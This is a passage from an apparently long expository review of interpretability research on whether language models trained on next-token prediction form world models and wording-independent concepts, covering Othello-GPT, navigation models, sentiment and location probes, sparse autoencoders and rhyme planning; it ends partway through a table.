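This is good evidence that networks can learn concepts during training that the final loss does not require, at least in the last representation. The grouping faded as the loss approached its minimum. Attribute structure often remained visible in earlier layers, though, so the networks had not necessarily lost all trace of colour.

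The implications for large models are less clear. They usually train on most of their text once or a few times, not 10,000 times, so they may never reach the stage where the grouping fades. Short contexts do repeat and may supply some of the links that long ones lack. Zhao and colleagues leave open how much of the structure in real models comes from these short contexts.

### Features that do not help with the next token

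Under Hong's argument, a representation can drop anything that doesn't affect the next token, but real networks often keep such information. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain this in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* by tracing how the loss on each token adjusts the network.

A transformer computes a representation at every position in the text, using the same parameters each time, and later positions can draw on earlier ones through attention. A feature at a given position can therefore arise by three routes:

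- **Direct learning:** the feature helps to predict the token that comes immediately next.
- **Pre-caching:** the feature helps later positions that look back at this one, so errors in their predictions also adjust what the network computes here.
- **Circuit sharing:** the feature is useful at some other position, and because the parameters are the same everywhere, the network computes it here as well.

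To separate these routes, Rofin and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on two artificial tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens, such as B A C B A C B A B C. In the Majority task, the next ten tokens repeat whichever token was most frequent, here B. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often came right after an A, here C.

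During the random half, nothing helps to predict the next token, so a network trained at each position only to predict the next token would not benefit from keeping a running count. Yet in ordinary networks trained on Majority, probes on representations from the random half could identify which token had appeared most often so far.

The researchers then blocked both indirect routes. They stopped pre-caching by preventing errors at one position from adjusting the computation at other positions through attention, and they stopped circuit sharing by giving the two halves of the sequence separate parameters. The probes did worst with both routes blocked and improved when either was restored.

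Conditioned Majority needs an extra step, because the network has to mark each token that follows an A and later find the most common marked token. The mark doesn't help predict the immediate next token at any position, so there is nothing useful for circuit sharing to copy. Networks without pre-caching failed to learn the task, whether or not the two halves shared parameters.

Blocking pre-caching also raised the loss on simple children's stories by 30%, from 2.53 to 3.29. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about as well without it, so simple syntax seems useful enough for predicting the next token that it arises directly. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked how far through the story a token was. Rofin and colleagues also found that the indirect routes contributed to learning in a network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

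These experiments weaken the objection that next-token training doesn't reward a model for representing anything beyond the next token. Training lowers the total loss over a text, so it can reward information that becomes useful a hundred tokens later. This doesn't always work, since networks trained on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding puzzle never learned to look ahead. A transformer also doesn't have to work out a fact early, because it can often go back to the original words when the fact is needed.

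### Equal loss with a different internal organisation

If low prediction error forced a particular internal organisation, different kinds of network that predict equally well should share it. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) tested this in a world simple enough that the best predictions can be calculated exactly. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down. It must finish at a fixed point but otherwise moves at random. The networks are given up to eight moves and predict the next one.

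The walker's position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict its whole future, but predicting only the next step can require less information. For example, if the walker has to finish where it started and is back at the centre, each direction has a probability of 25% whether it has made two moves or six. In another version, obstacles block the squares to the left and right of three positions, including the centre. At all three, the walker can go only up or down, with equal probability, though its later moves depend on which position it occupies.

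The researchers trained 36 transformers and 60 recurrent networks, which keep only a running summary of the moves. Both kinds reached essentially the lowest possible loss, except the smallest recurrent networks, which fell measurably short in the version with obstacles. Probes could recover the walker's position and the time from both kinds of network.

The transformers, however, represented this information in a separate stage. Their first attention layer averaged the moves so far, treating left and right as opposites, and likewise up and down. After right, right, up, left, the average is a quarter of a step to the right and a quarter of a step up, which is the walker's position divided by the number of moves. The two coordinates of this average, together with a measure of time, accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the representations at that stage. Transformers trained with different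 end points and obstacles had very similar coordinates there, and only later layers adapted the coordinates to the task.

In the recurrent networks, the same coordinates accounted for only 48% to 79% of the variation, and the rest was other information. These networks had to keep track of the position too, since they can't look back at earlier moves, but they never had a stage that separated it from the other information.

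This is a counterexample to the claim that reaching the lowest loss requires every network to build the same separate world state. Networks may still need the information, since both kinds of network had it. The transformers also kept position and time even when the next step didn't depend on them, apparently because averaging the moves made this easy. A network's design can therefore produce a tidy representation that low loss alone doesn't require. The comparison covers only small networks in a tiny world, and the researchers did not test them on longer walks or in other unfamiliar conditions.

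### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to try to build a good predictor that lacks a given concept. Researchers could generate text from known topics and train networks on it with a penalty that grows whenever a classifier can recover the topic from the intermediate layers. The penalty would have to exclude the last representation, because the predictions depend on the topic information there. For comparison, researchers could train other networks with the same kind of penalty for a property that doesn't affect the text.

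If the penalised networks reached the same loss as ordinary ones of the same size, an explicit internal representation of the topic would be helpful at most. If they matched ordinary networks only when they were enormously larger, networks of feasible size would need the representation, and the experiment would show how large a network must be to do without it. The main difficulty is that a network might learn to represent the topic in a form the classifier can't detect. The researchers would have to try more powerful classifiers, and use interventions to check whether such a representation was still driving the predictions.

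A theorem could also answer the question by giving the minimum size a network needs to reach a certain loss without the concept. None of the three theoretical results does this, because each assumes a model with enough capacity to fit its data.

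## Whether models trained on small artificial worlds recover their rules

Researchers can check what a network has learned much more easily when it is trained on board games than on ordinary text. Nobody can list all the facts behind a newspaper article, but a short program can work out the exact position after any list of moves. Researchers can then check square by square whether the network tracks that position. They can also generate as many games as they like and know which ones the network has never seen.

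### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so to find the legal moves, a player must know the current colours, which a list of moves doesn't include.

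Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of earlier moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are filled at the start. Nothing in the input indicated that the tokens stood for squares, that some squares were neighbours, or that there were two players. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

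On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship version's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every training game that began with it, and trained the network again. The retrained network's top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time on test games it could not have seen, though some positions in those games can also arise from other openings.

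Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's representations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. But a probe with an extra layer can work out some of the colours itself, so the researchers also adjusted the representations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, then let the network finish its prediction.

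Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers compared them with the network's top eight predictions and counted the mistakes. Over 1,000 positions, the original predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes when judged against the altered board. After the intervention, the average was 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the network's training data led to those boards, yet it mostly predicted the moves that would be legal on them.

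### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The need for a more complex probe left some doubt about how the network stored the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories. The network marks each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. This is efficient, because the rules are the same for both players. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" never got above about 75%.

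With these categories, the intervention also became much simpler. Adding the "mine" direction to the representation changed a disc's owner and reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. A probe can therefore fail just because the researcher's categories differ from the network's.

Nanda and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. By then, few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so a simple rule about neighbouring discs might be enough to find them. But changing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, so they suspect that the network uses both a board model and simpler rules.

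In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar board features.

### Programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether a language model learns what program commands mean. Their programs move a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with five commands, such as "move" and "turn right". Each training text showed five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself, but never the grids at the steps in between. After training on 500,000 such texts, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

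Researchers trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the network's internal activity as the network wrote each command. The most powerful probe averaged 82.3% accuracy and a linear one 63.2%. But the network might have stored only the starting grids and the commands so far, in which case the probe, rather than the network, would have learned what the commands do.

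Jin and Rinard tested this by changing the meanings of the commands. They kept the same programs and representations, but recalculated where the robot would be if "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In a more extreme version, "turn right" meant "move", and the other commands also changed meaning. They then trained new probes to predict the recalculated states. If the network had stored only a list of commands, the new probes should have learned the new meanings as easily as the old probes learned the real ones.

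| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One extra layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two extra layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy fell in every case, so the representations fit the real meanings better than the altered ones. But the most powerful probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped, which suggests that the probe itself computed much of the meaning. The harsher version produces bigger drops, though this may be partly because its imaginary states are harder to calculate. The result is evidence that the network tracks the robot, but it is much weaker than the Othello evidence, where changing the representation changed the moves the network predicted.

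This result does count against one of Bender and Koller's claims about code. They accepted that a learner could get meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to interpret the tests. Here the grids served as tests, and the network was trained only to predict the next token.

### A shape calculated in advance

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested a more specific prediction about the shape a network's representations should form. The training data came from a random process with three hidden states, each of which makes some tokens more likely than others. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each state. These three probabilities add up to 1, so together they define a point in a triangle.

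Suppose the observer starts by giving each of the three states a probability of one third, then sees a token that occurs 80% of the time in the first state and 10% of the time in each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the new probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%. Because the process may then change state, the point moves back towards the middle. Plotting the points for all possible sequences of tokens produces a fractal.

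The researchers calculated this fractal and then looked for it in a transformer trained on the tokens. They found a flat projection of the network's final representations that closely resembled it. A fractal is very unlikely to appear there by accident, so the network did contain the inferred probabilities in a simple form. Like a probe's score, however, the match doesn't show that the network uses them.

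### Valid turns on an impossible map

A low rate of illegal moves can be misleading. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh makes legal predictions in more than 99% of positions, although it contains no information about the board. The same paper proves that a model has fully recovered the rules if it always allows exactly the valid next tokens. Being *nearly* right guarantees very little. (Othello is a better test than the column game, since an untrained network usually picks illegal moves.)

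Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to Manhattan by training transformers to predict the next turn in computed routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Some models learned from the shortest routes, others from the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and others from random routes. Nearly all their predicted turns were valid, and linear probes could identify the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of start and end points 97% of the time.

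The researchers then compared pairs of routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The same onward routes should be open to both. They sampled 30 onward routes that the model's predictions allowed after the first route and checked whether its predictions also allowed them after the second. A single disagreement counted as a failure. In a separate test, they introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's predicted turn with another valid one. They also ran both tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT.

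| Training data | Same-state test | Valid without detours | Valid with a 10% chance of a detour at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes, simulated traffic | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random routes | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Random Othello | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The models trained on random data did far better. The amount of data doesn't fully explain this, because the traffic routes contained about 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest routes and the results were no better. Random routes and games include situations that sensible ones avoid, so they give the model examples of how to continue after an unusual turn or move.

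The same-state test may be too strict for models trained on championship games. The order of the moves may give a clue to how strong the players are, so a good predictor could reasonably treat two routes to the same position differently. The detour results are stronger evidence that a model lacks an accurate map, since with one it should be able to recover from a wrong turn.

The researchers had a program draw maps from the models' routes. It used real streets where it could and added a new one whenever a model turned where no street exists. Some streets on the resulting maps ran in the wrong direction for their labels, and others would need flyovers. When the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one, so the models' errors were not just random. The best-known of these maps comes from the model trained on random routes,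 which also handled detours best, so an impossible map is a poor guide to how well a model will navigate.

### Orbits without gravity

Planets are a natural next test, because people could predict orbits long before they could explain them. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that also explains much else:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

The gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new paths almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1.

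The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using 9,000 systems, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of test points produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple prediction method, the same search found Newton's law every time.

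The five formulas don't necessarily mean that the network contains five laws of gravity. The search returns a formula even when no simple one fits, and it may return a different one for each sample. The network also didn't need force to predict the paths, because in these simulations a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path and Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where it goes. The researchers partly allowed for this by supplying two true forces from each test system, after which only the distance varies. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the network still failed. The experiment is good evidence that excellent prediction doesn't automatically lead to the deeper explanation, at least where a shallower one predicts just as well.

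In the same paper, the researchers also tested networks on Othello. They gave every position a random yes-or-no label, trained the networks further on 100 examples, and checked whether each network gave the same answer when different orders of moves led to the same position. Transformers previously trained on Othello scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and ones without that earlier training scored 0.71. Networks trained to write out the board often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves. These networks also tended to treat different positions alike if the legal moves were the same.

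Prior training did help with other tasks. In predicting which colour had more discs, a transformer that had learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. So the network had learned something useful about the board, even though the board didn't guide how it generalised from the random labels.

### Squares that matter for the next move

Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation for this uneven knowledge. At any point in a game of Othello, the discs on some squares affect which moves are legal, while those on others don't. The team trained a transformer on random games and compared probes for the two kinds of square. The probes did better on squares that mattered for the next move, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

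They then traced which parts of the training signal had led the network to represent each square. The error on the immediate next move had helped it represent the squares that mattered for that move, but had no clear effect on the others. The network learned those only through the two indirect routes, from errors on later moves and from using the same parameters at every position. It therefore represents the board most accurately where the next prediction depends on it. A disc that makes no difference now may decide which moves are legal several turns later, but training does less to make the network keep track of it in the meantime.

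### A left turn that doesn't undo a right turn

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, September 2026) shows how completely a network can miss a simple rule. Detkov and Thomson built worlds of 1,024 places connected by actions. The connections are random except that they obey a rule, for example that "left" and "right" always undo each other, so if "left" leads from place 1 to place 2, "right" must lead from 2 back to 1. They trained networks on 95% of the connections and tested them on the rest, all of which can be worked out from the rule and the training connections.

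With ordinary training, the networks learned every connection they had seen but did no better than chance on the others. Making the transformer about 17 times larger didn't help, and other kinds of network failed too. The researchers then hid the intermediate places, so that the network saw "1, left, right" instead of "1, left, 2, right". It still had to predict where each action led, but the input no longer showed its current place. Accuracy on the unseen connections rose to an average of 96% for three kinds of rule: one action undoing another, two actions giving the same result in either order, and one action having the same result as two others in succession. No network learned the rule that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start.

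Even then, the networks were much less accurate when one inference depended on another. Networks trained on paths of two actions got 95% of the connections right when these followed directly from what they had seen. Accuracy fell to 49% for connections that required working out another unseen connection first, and to 15% with one more step. Training on paths of four actions raised the 49% to 95%.

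Detkov and Thomson found a similar pattern in pretrained language models after further training on family relations between people with invented names. The models learned almost nothing about unseen grandparents from sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", but reached 73% accuracy with sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". They did not learn to infer children from parents with either wording, a failure that Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse. This inference is harder when a parent has several children, because "Ines's child" no longer picks out one person.

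A network can easily fit these worlds by memorizing connections instead of learning the rule. With two actions there are only 2,048 connections, and even the smallest transformer had about 330,000 parameters. A table of the connections seen in training already gives the lowest possible training loss, so learning the rule would not reduce it further. The result is therefore strong evidence that low loss does not force a network to learn a rule when it has room for a table. It is much weaker evidence about Othello, which has far too many possible games to store.

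### A map or a patchwork

The favourable and unfavourable results can both be right, because the tests measure different things. A successful probe on a taxi model shows that its representation contains the current intersection. But the representation may also contain traces of the route, which can lead the model to make different predictions after two routes to the same intersection. Interventions on Othello-GPT show that its representation of the board affects the next move it predicts, but they don't show that the network uses that representation for every prediction.

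How much of a world a model recovers also depends on which parts of that world help it predict its training data. Distinguishing legal from illegal moves in all sorts of positions helps a network predict random Othello games, and the network trained on them passed even the harsh same-state test. Shortest routes rarely use some streets, so a model can predict the routes well without learning much about those streets. Human writing mostly describes usual situations, so it probably resembles the shortest routes to some degree.

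A better test for a patchwork would combine the two approaches. Researchers could take two different sequences of moves that lead to the same state, in a world where moves are random so that their order carries no extra information. They would then extend both with the same long series of moves, including unusual ones, and measure in bits how far the model's predictions differ at each step. The difference would stay close to zero if the model had a coherent world model, but it would grow in unfamiliar situations if the model had a patchwork, even if the first few predictions agreed.

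Researchers could then change one disc in the network's board representation and check the model's predictions over the next 20 moves, instead of only the next one. A coherent model's predictions should reflect all the consequences of the change, including those that appear only late in the game. The main difficulty is that a transformer can recompute the old board from the original moves, so the researchers would have to repeat the change at every later step, updating it as discs change colour.

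## Whether large language models hold concepts independent of wording

Researchers test large language models for one concept at a time, such as sentiment or location, because they lack the complete record of the model's world that they have for Othello. They look for a feature in the model that tracks the concept. The feature should respond to the concept in different words, and preferably in different languages, and changing the feature should change the model's output accordingly.

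In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, an interview in Persuasion, the computer scientist reduces this research to two questions about a network: "what does it know, and what does it use?" Researchers use probes to address the first question and interventions to address the second.

### A direction for sentiment

OpenAI's sentiment neuron came from a network trained only on product reviews. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looked for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, base models trained on general text. The researchers gave the smallest GPT-2 short film reviews that differed only in whether the adjectives and verbs were positive or negative. They subtracted the model's average representation of the negative adjectives from that of the positive ones to get a candidate direction for sentiment.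 Four other methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

The sentiment direction reflects more than whether individual words are pleasant or unpleasant. In "You never fail", GPT-2 represents "fail" as negative in its early layers and positive by the tenth. Across 27 examples of negation, the sign flipped in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method used to find the direction. Counting pleasant and unpleasant words would misclassify these sentences. In Pythia-1.4B, a direction learned from English adjectives also picked out emotional words in the French translation of *Harry Potter*, though this was an illustration and was not scored.

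For the main intervention, the researchers had Pythia-2.8B classify sentences from film reviews. They kept only sentences that had a comma and that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Then they removed the sentiment direction by subtracting the part of each representation that lay along it, at every token and layer. Accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

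Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, although commas have no sentiment. The model apparently gathers the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark and reads it from there later. In stories about who likes parties, it relied more on punctuation as Tigges and colleagues added irrelevant text before the question. This is good evidence that a base model stores sentiment separately from the words that expressed it, and uses it. But sentiment is a simple concept, and the 76% figure comes from one fairly small model on one kind of sentence.

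### Maps and dates

Location is a harder case because it is usually difficult to infer from a place's name. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran 39,585 place names through the Llama-2 base models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the representation of each name's last token. On new names, the probe for the largest model had an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The R² was 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died (0.84) and when songs, films and books came out (0.89).

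The model might store only which country a place is in, leaving the probe to learn where each country lies. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time from the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was withheld, compared with 0.5 for random guesses. The probe put withheld countries in roughly the right position relative to other countries, but not in their true locations. The researchers call this weak evidence for a real map, since a set of features for larger regions could produce the same result.

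Spelling is another possible shortcut. A name such as "Iowa's Dallas County" contains its own location, and the letter patterns of a Polish town differ from those of a Brazilian one. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well simple counts of letter or word sequences predict what a probe is supposed to find. The useful figure is then how much of the remaining gap the probe closes:

share of gap closed = (probe score − text score) / (1 − text score)

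For the world map, the probe scores 0.91 and the text score is 0.61, so the probe closes 77% of the gap between the text score and a perfect score of 1, calculated as (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61). This table gives R² for places and accuracy for the rest.

| What the probe predicts | Text alone | Probe | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
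| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | no clear gain |
| Truth of statements on a new topic | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Age, gender, education or income of a chat user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | no clear gain |

The best evidence from probes that a concept can be independent of wording comes from work on truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. A probe trained only on number comparisons also recognised correct translations of Spanish words 97% of the time, although the two topics share almost no wording and a classifier using only word counts did no better than chance. Testing the probe on more number comparisons is weaker evidence, because there word counts alone are enough to score 0.97 to 0.99.

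The probes for chat users do no better than word counts because the simulated users were made to reveal their age or education in what they wrote. Garg points out that such a test cannot show whether the model represents these attributes.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found a single unit in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 whose value rises with the release date of a work. When they fixed it at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19…", the predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book. Researchers could test the map in the same way by shifting a city's representation eastwards and checking whether the model then gives it a time zone and neighbours that are too far east.

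### Dictionaries of features

In the studies so far, the researchers chose the concept before they looked for it. A feature dictionary works the other way round. A small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

representation ≈ z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + z₃·d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. Nearly all the z values are zero for any given token. A dictionary for the small Google model Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 directions, of which about 160 are active at a time. People, or more often another language model, then label each direction by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

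In 2024, Anthropic built such dictionaries for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had millions of entries. The best-known entry responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers increased the entry's activation, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. This entry passes both parts of the test, but it is one of a few that the researchers chose to present.

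Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed that sensible labels for a dictionary's entries aren't enough to establish that a model has learned concepts. They built dictionaries for Pythia models and for copies of those models with random numbers in place of the learned parameters. A language model labelled 100 entries per dictionary, then was scored on how well it could use each label to pick out the tokens that activate the entry. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. This makes sense because a random network still passes on much of the information about which word it has just read, so an entry that responds only to "horse" gets an accurate label even if the network has learned nothing.

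In the same experiment, however, entries from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while entries in random networks stayed tied to one token or a few. One would expect this difference if training produces features that depend less on wording. Still, responding to many tokens doesn't prove that an entry represents an abstract concept. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared, the entries also responded to many different tokens, but their labels were close to useless.

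The dictionary may also contain entries that don't match any real feature of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four dictionary designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the dictionaries reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones.

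Korznikov and colleagues then built dictionaries for real models but fixed some parts at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from random starting points. On standard tests these did about as well as normal dictionaries:

| Test | Partly random dictionary | Fully trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well single entries match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
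| How well changing entries edits the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The language models in this experiment were normal and only the dictionaries were partly random, so the result is not evidence that the models lack concepts. It does mean that an entry with a convincing label may not be a unit the model uses, and that even a successful edit needs a comparison. A label is a guess, made by a person or generated by another model, based on the examples that activate the entry most strongly. An entry called "Golden Gate Bridge" might respond to something broader when it is weakly active. A label is best used as a testable prediction of what will happen when somebody changes the entry.

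### The same idea in several languages

Google's 2017 translation network gave similar representations to translations of the same sentence, but nobody changed those representations to see what effect it would have. Wu, Yu and colleagues did so with general language models in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), after first comparing 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four models. Translations had more similar representations than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. English and Chinese share neither an alphabet nor much vocabulary, so spelling can't explain the similarity.

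The researchers also applied each model's output layer to its intermediate representations, which shows what token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its representations from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, which trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. In BLOOM, whose training text was more evenly balanced, no language dominated, but the representations of translations were still similar. The shared representations seem to lie near the words of whichever language the model saw most in training.

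One of their tests controls for wording especially well. They paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal description of who did what. They then swapped the two names in the description, which makes Evelyn the seller but keeps the same words, so a representation that only recorded which words appear would match both descriptions equally well. In most of the models, representations of the sentence were closer to the correct description than to the swapped one, though BLOOM did little better than chance.

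Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's representations of "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This changed the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as using the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words, with little loss of fluency. In an experiment on sums, they made the model continue "4=1+" with 2 instead of 3. The model then added "+1" to make the sum right, at rates that reached 90% or more. This correction is less impressive than it looks, because any model that can add should continue "4=1+2" this way.

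Anthropic traced a similar process in more detail in 2025 by having Claude 3.5 Haiku complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. These activated features for largeness, and separate features for each language then determined the word. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language. This result is close to ideal on the test, but it comes from one prompt in one model, and the researchers had to label the features themselves.

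Other work suggests that surface form still matters a good deal. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that script counts for more than the structure of a language. Hindi and Urdu are closely related but use different scripts. According to *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), earlier studies found that models can transfer what they learn from one to the other, but imperfectly, partly because the vocabularies differ. These findings are compatible with a shared space, since one representation can contain both a meaning and the script it was written in, but they count against the idea that a model discards the wording once it has the meaning.

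### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A model cannot copy a word from text that does not yet contain it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku represents words before writing them by giving it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with the last word, which suggests that the planned word had helped shape the words before it.

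Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, objected that this rests on a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each rhyme in a pair, they averaged the model's representations at the end of many first lines, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding that difference at a single token changed the rhyme several words later. For example, Gemma2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" once the difference was added. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes.

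This intervention alone doesn't prove that the model planned ahead. It may only make the model treat the first line as ending in a different sound, which it then looks up at the end of the second. So Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply that word again. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the second line must already have been leading up to it. In a separate test on questions, all 23 models wrote "a" instead of "an" before the noun when they were pushed from an answer like "eye" towards one like "heart".

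Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a clear case of information that a model contains but doesn't use. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the representation of the line break. When they replaced that representation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the replacement had almost no effect in any other model. Those models instead used the last word of the first line when they needed the rhyme, and replacing that word's representation did change it. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models plan at the line break.

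*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition of planning, under which a representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model to write a later word and to choose earlier words that fit it. The study tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer "accountant" requires "an". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. The largest model had features for "accountant" before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. In models that had failed, amplifying these features fivefold often produced "an", whereas amplifying random features did not help.

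The same models did much less planning in couplets. Altering the rhyme features changed the final word in about 40% of cases in the larger models, but the rest of the line suited the new rhyme no better than the original line did. A few features did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several words ahead is rare in these models, though it increases with model size.

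The four studies use different tests, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues test whether the rhyme at the end of a line influences the words before it at all, and small models pass. Hanna and Ameisen test whether changing the plan produces a better-fitting line, and models with 14 billion parameters mostly fail. Together they suggest that models often represent what is coming but make limited use of it, usually a word or two ahead.

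### Separating prediction from reward

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning, since the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model predicted "a". A model trained with rewards for its own answers has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage planning more. Maar and colleagues found planning in base models, so post-training isn't necessary for it, but the post-trained versions tended to score higher.

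The table lists the training behind the main findings, since only base models test prediction alone.

| Finding | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction | GPT-2, Pythia | pretraining only |
| Maps and dates | Llama-2 | pretraining only |
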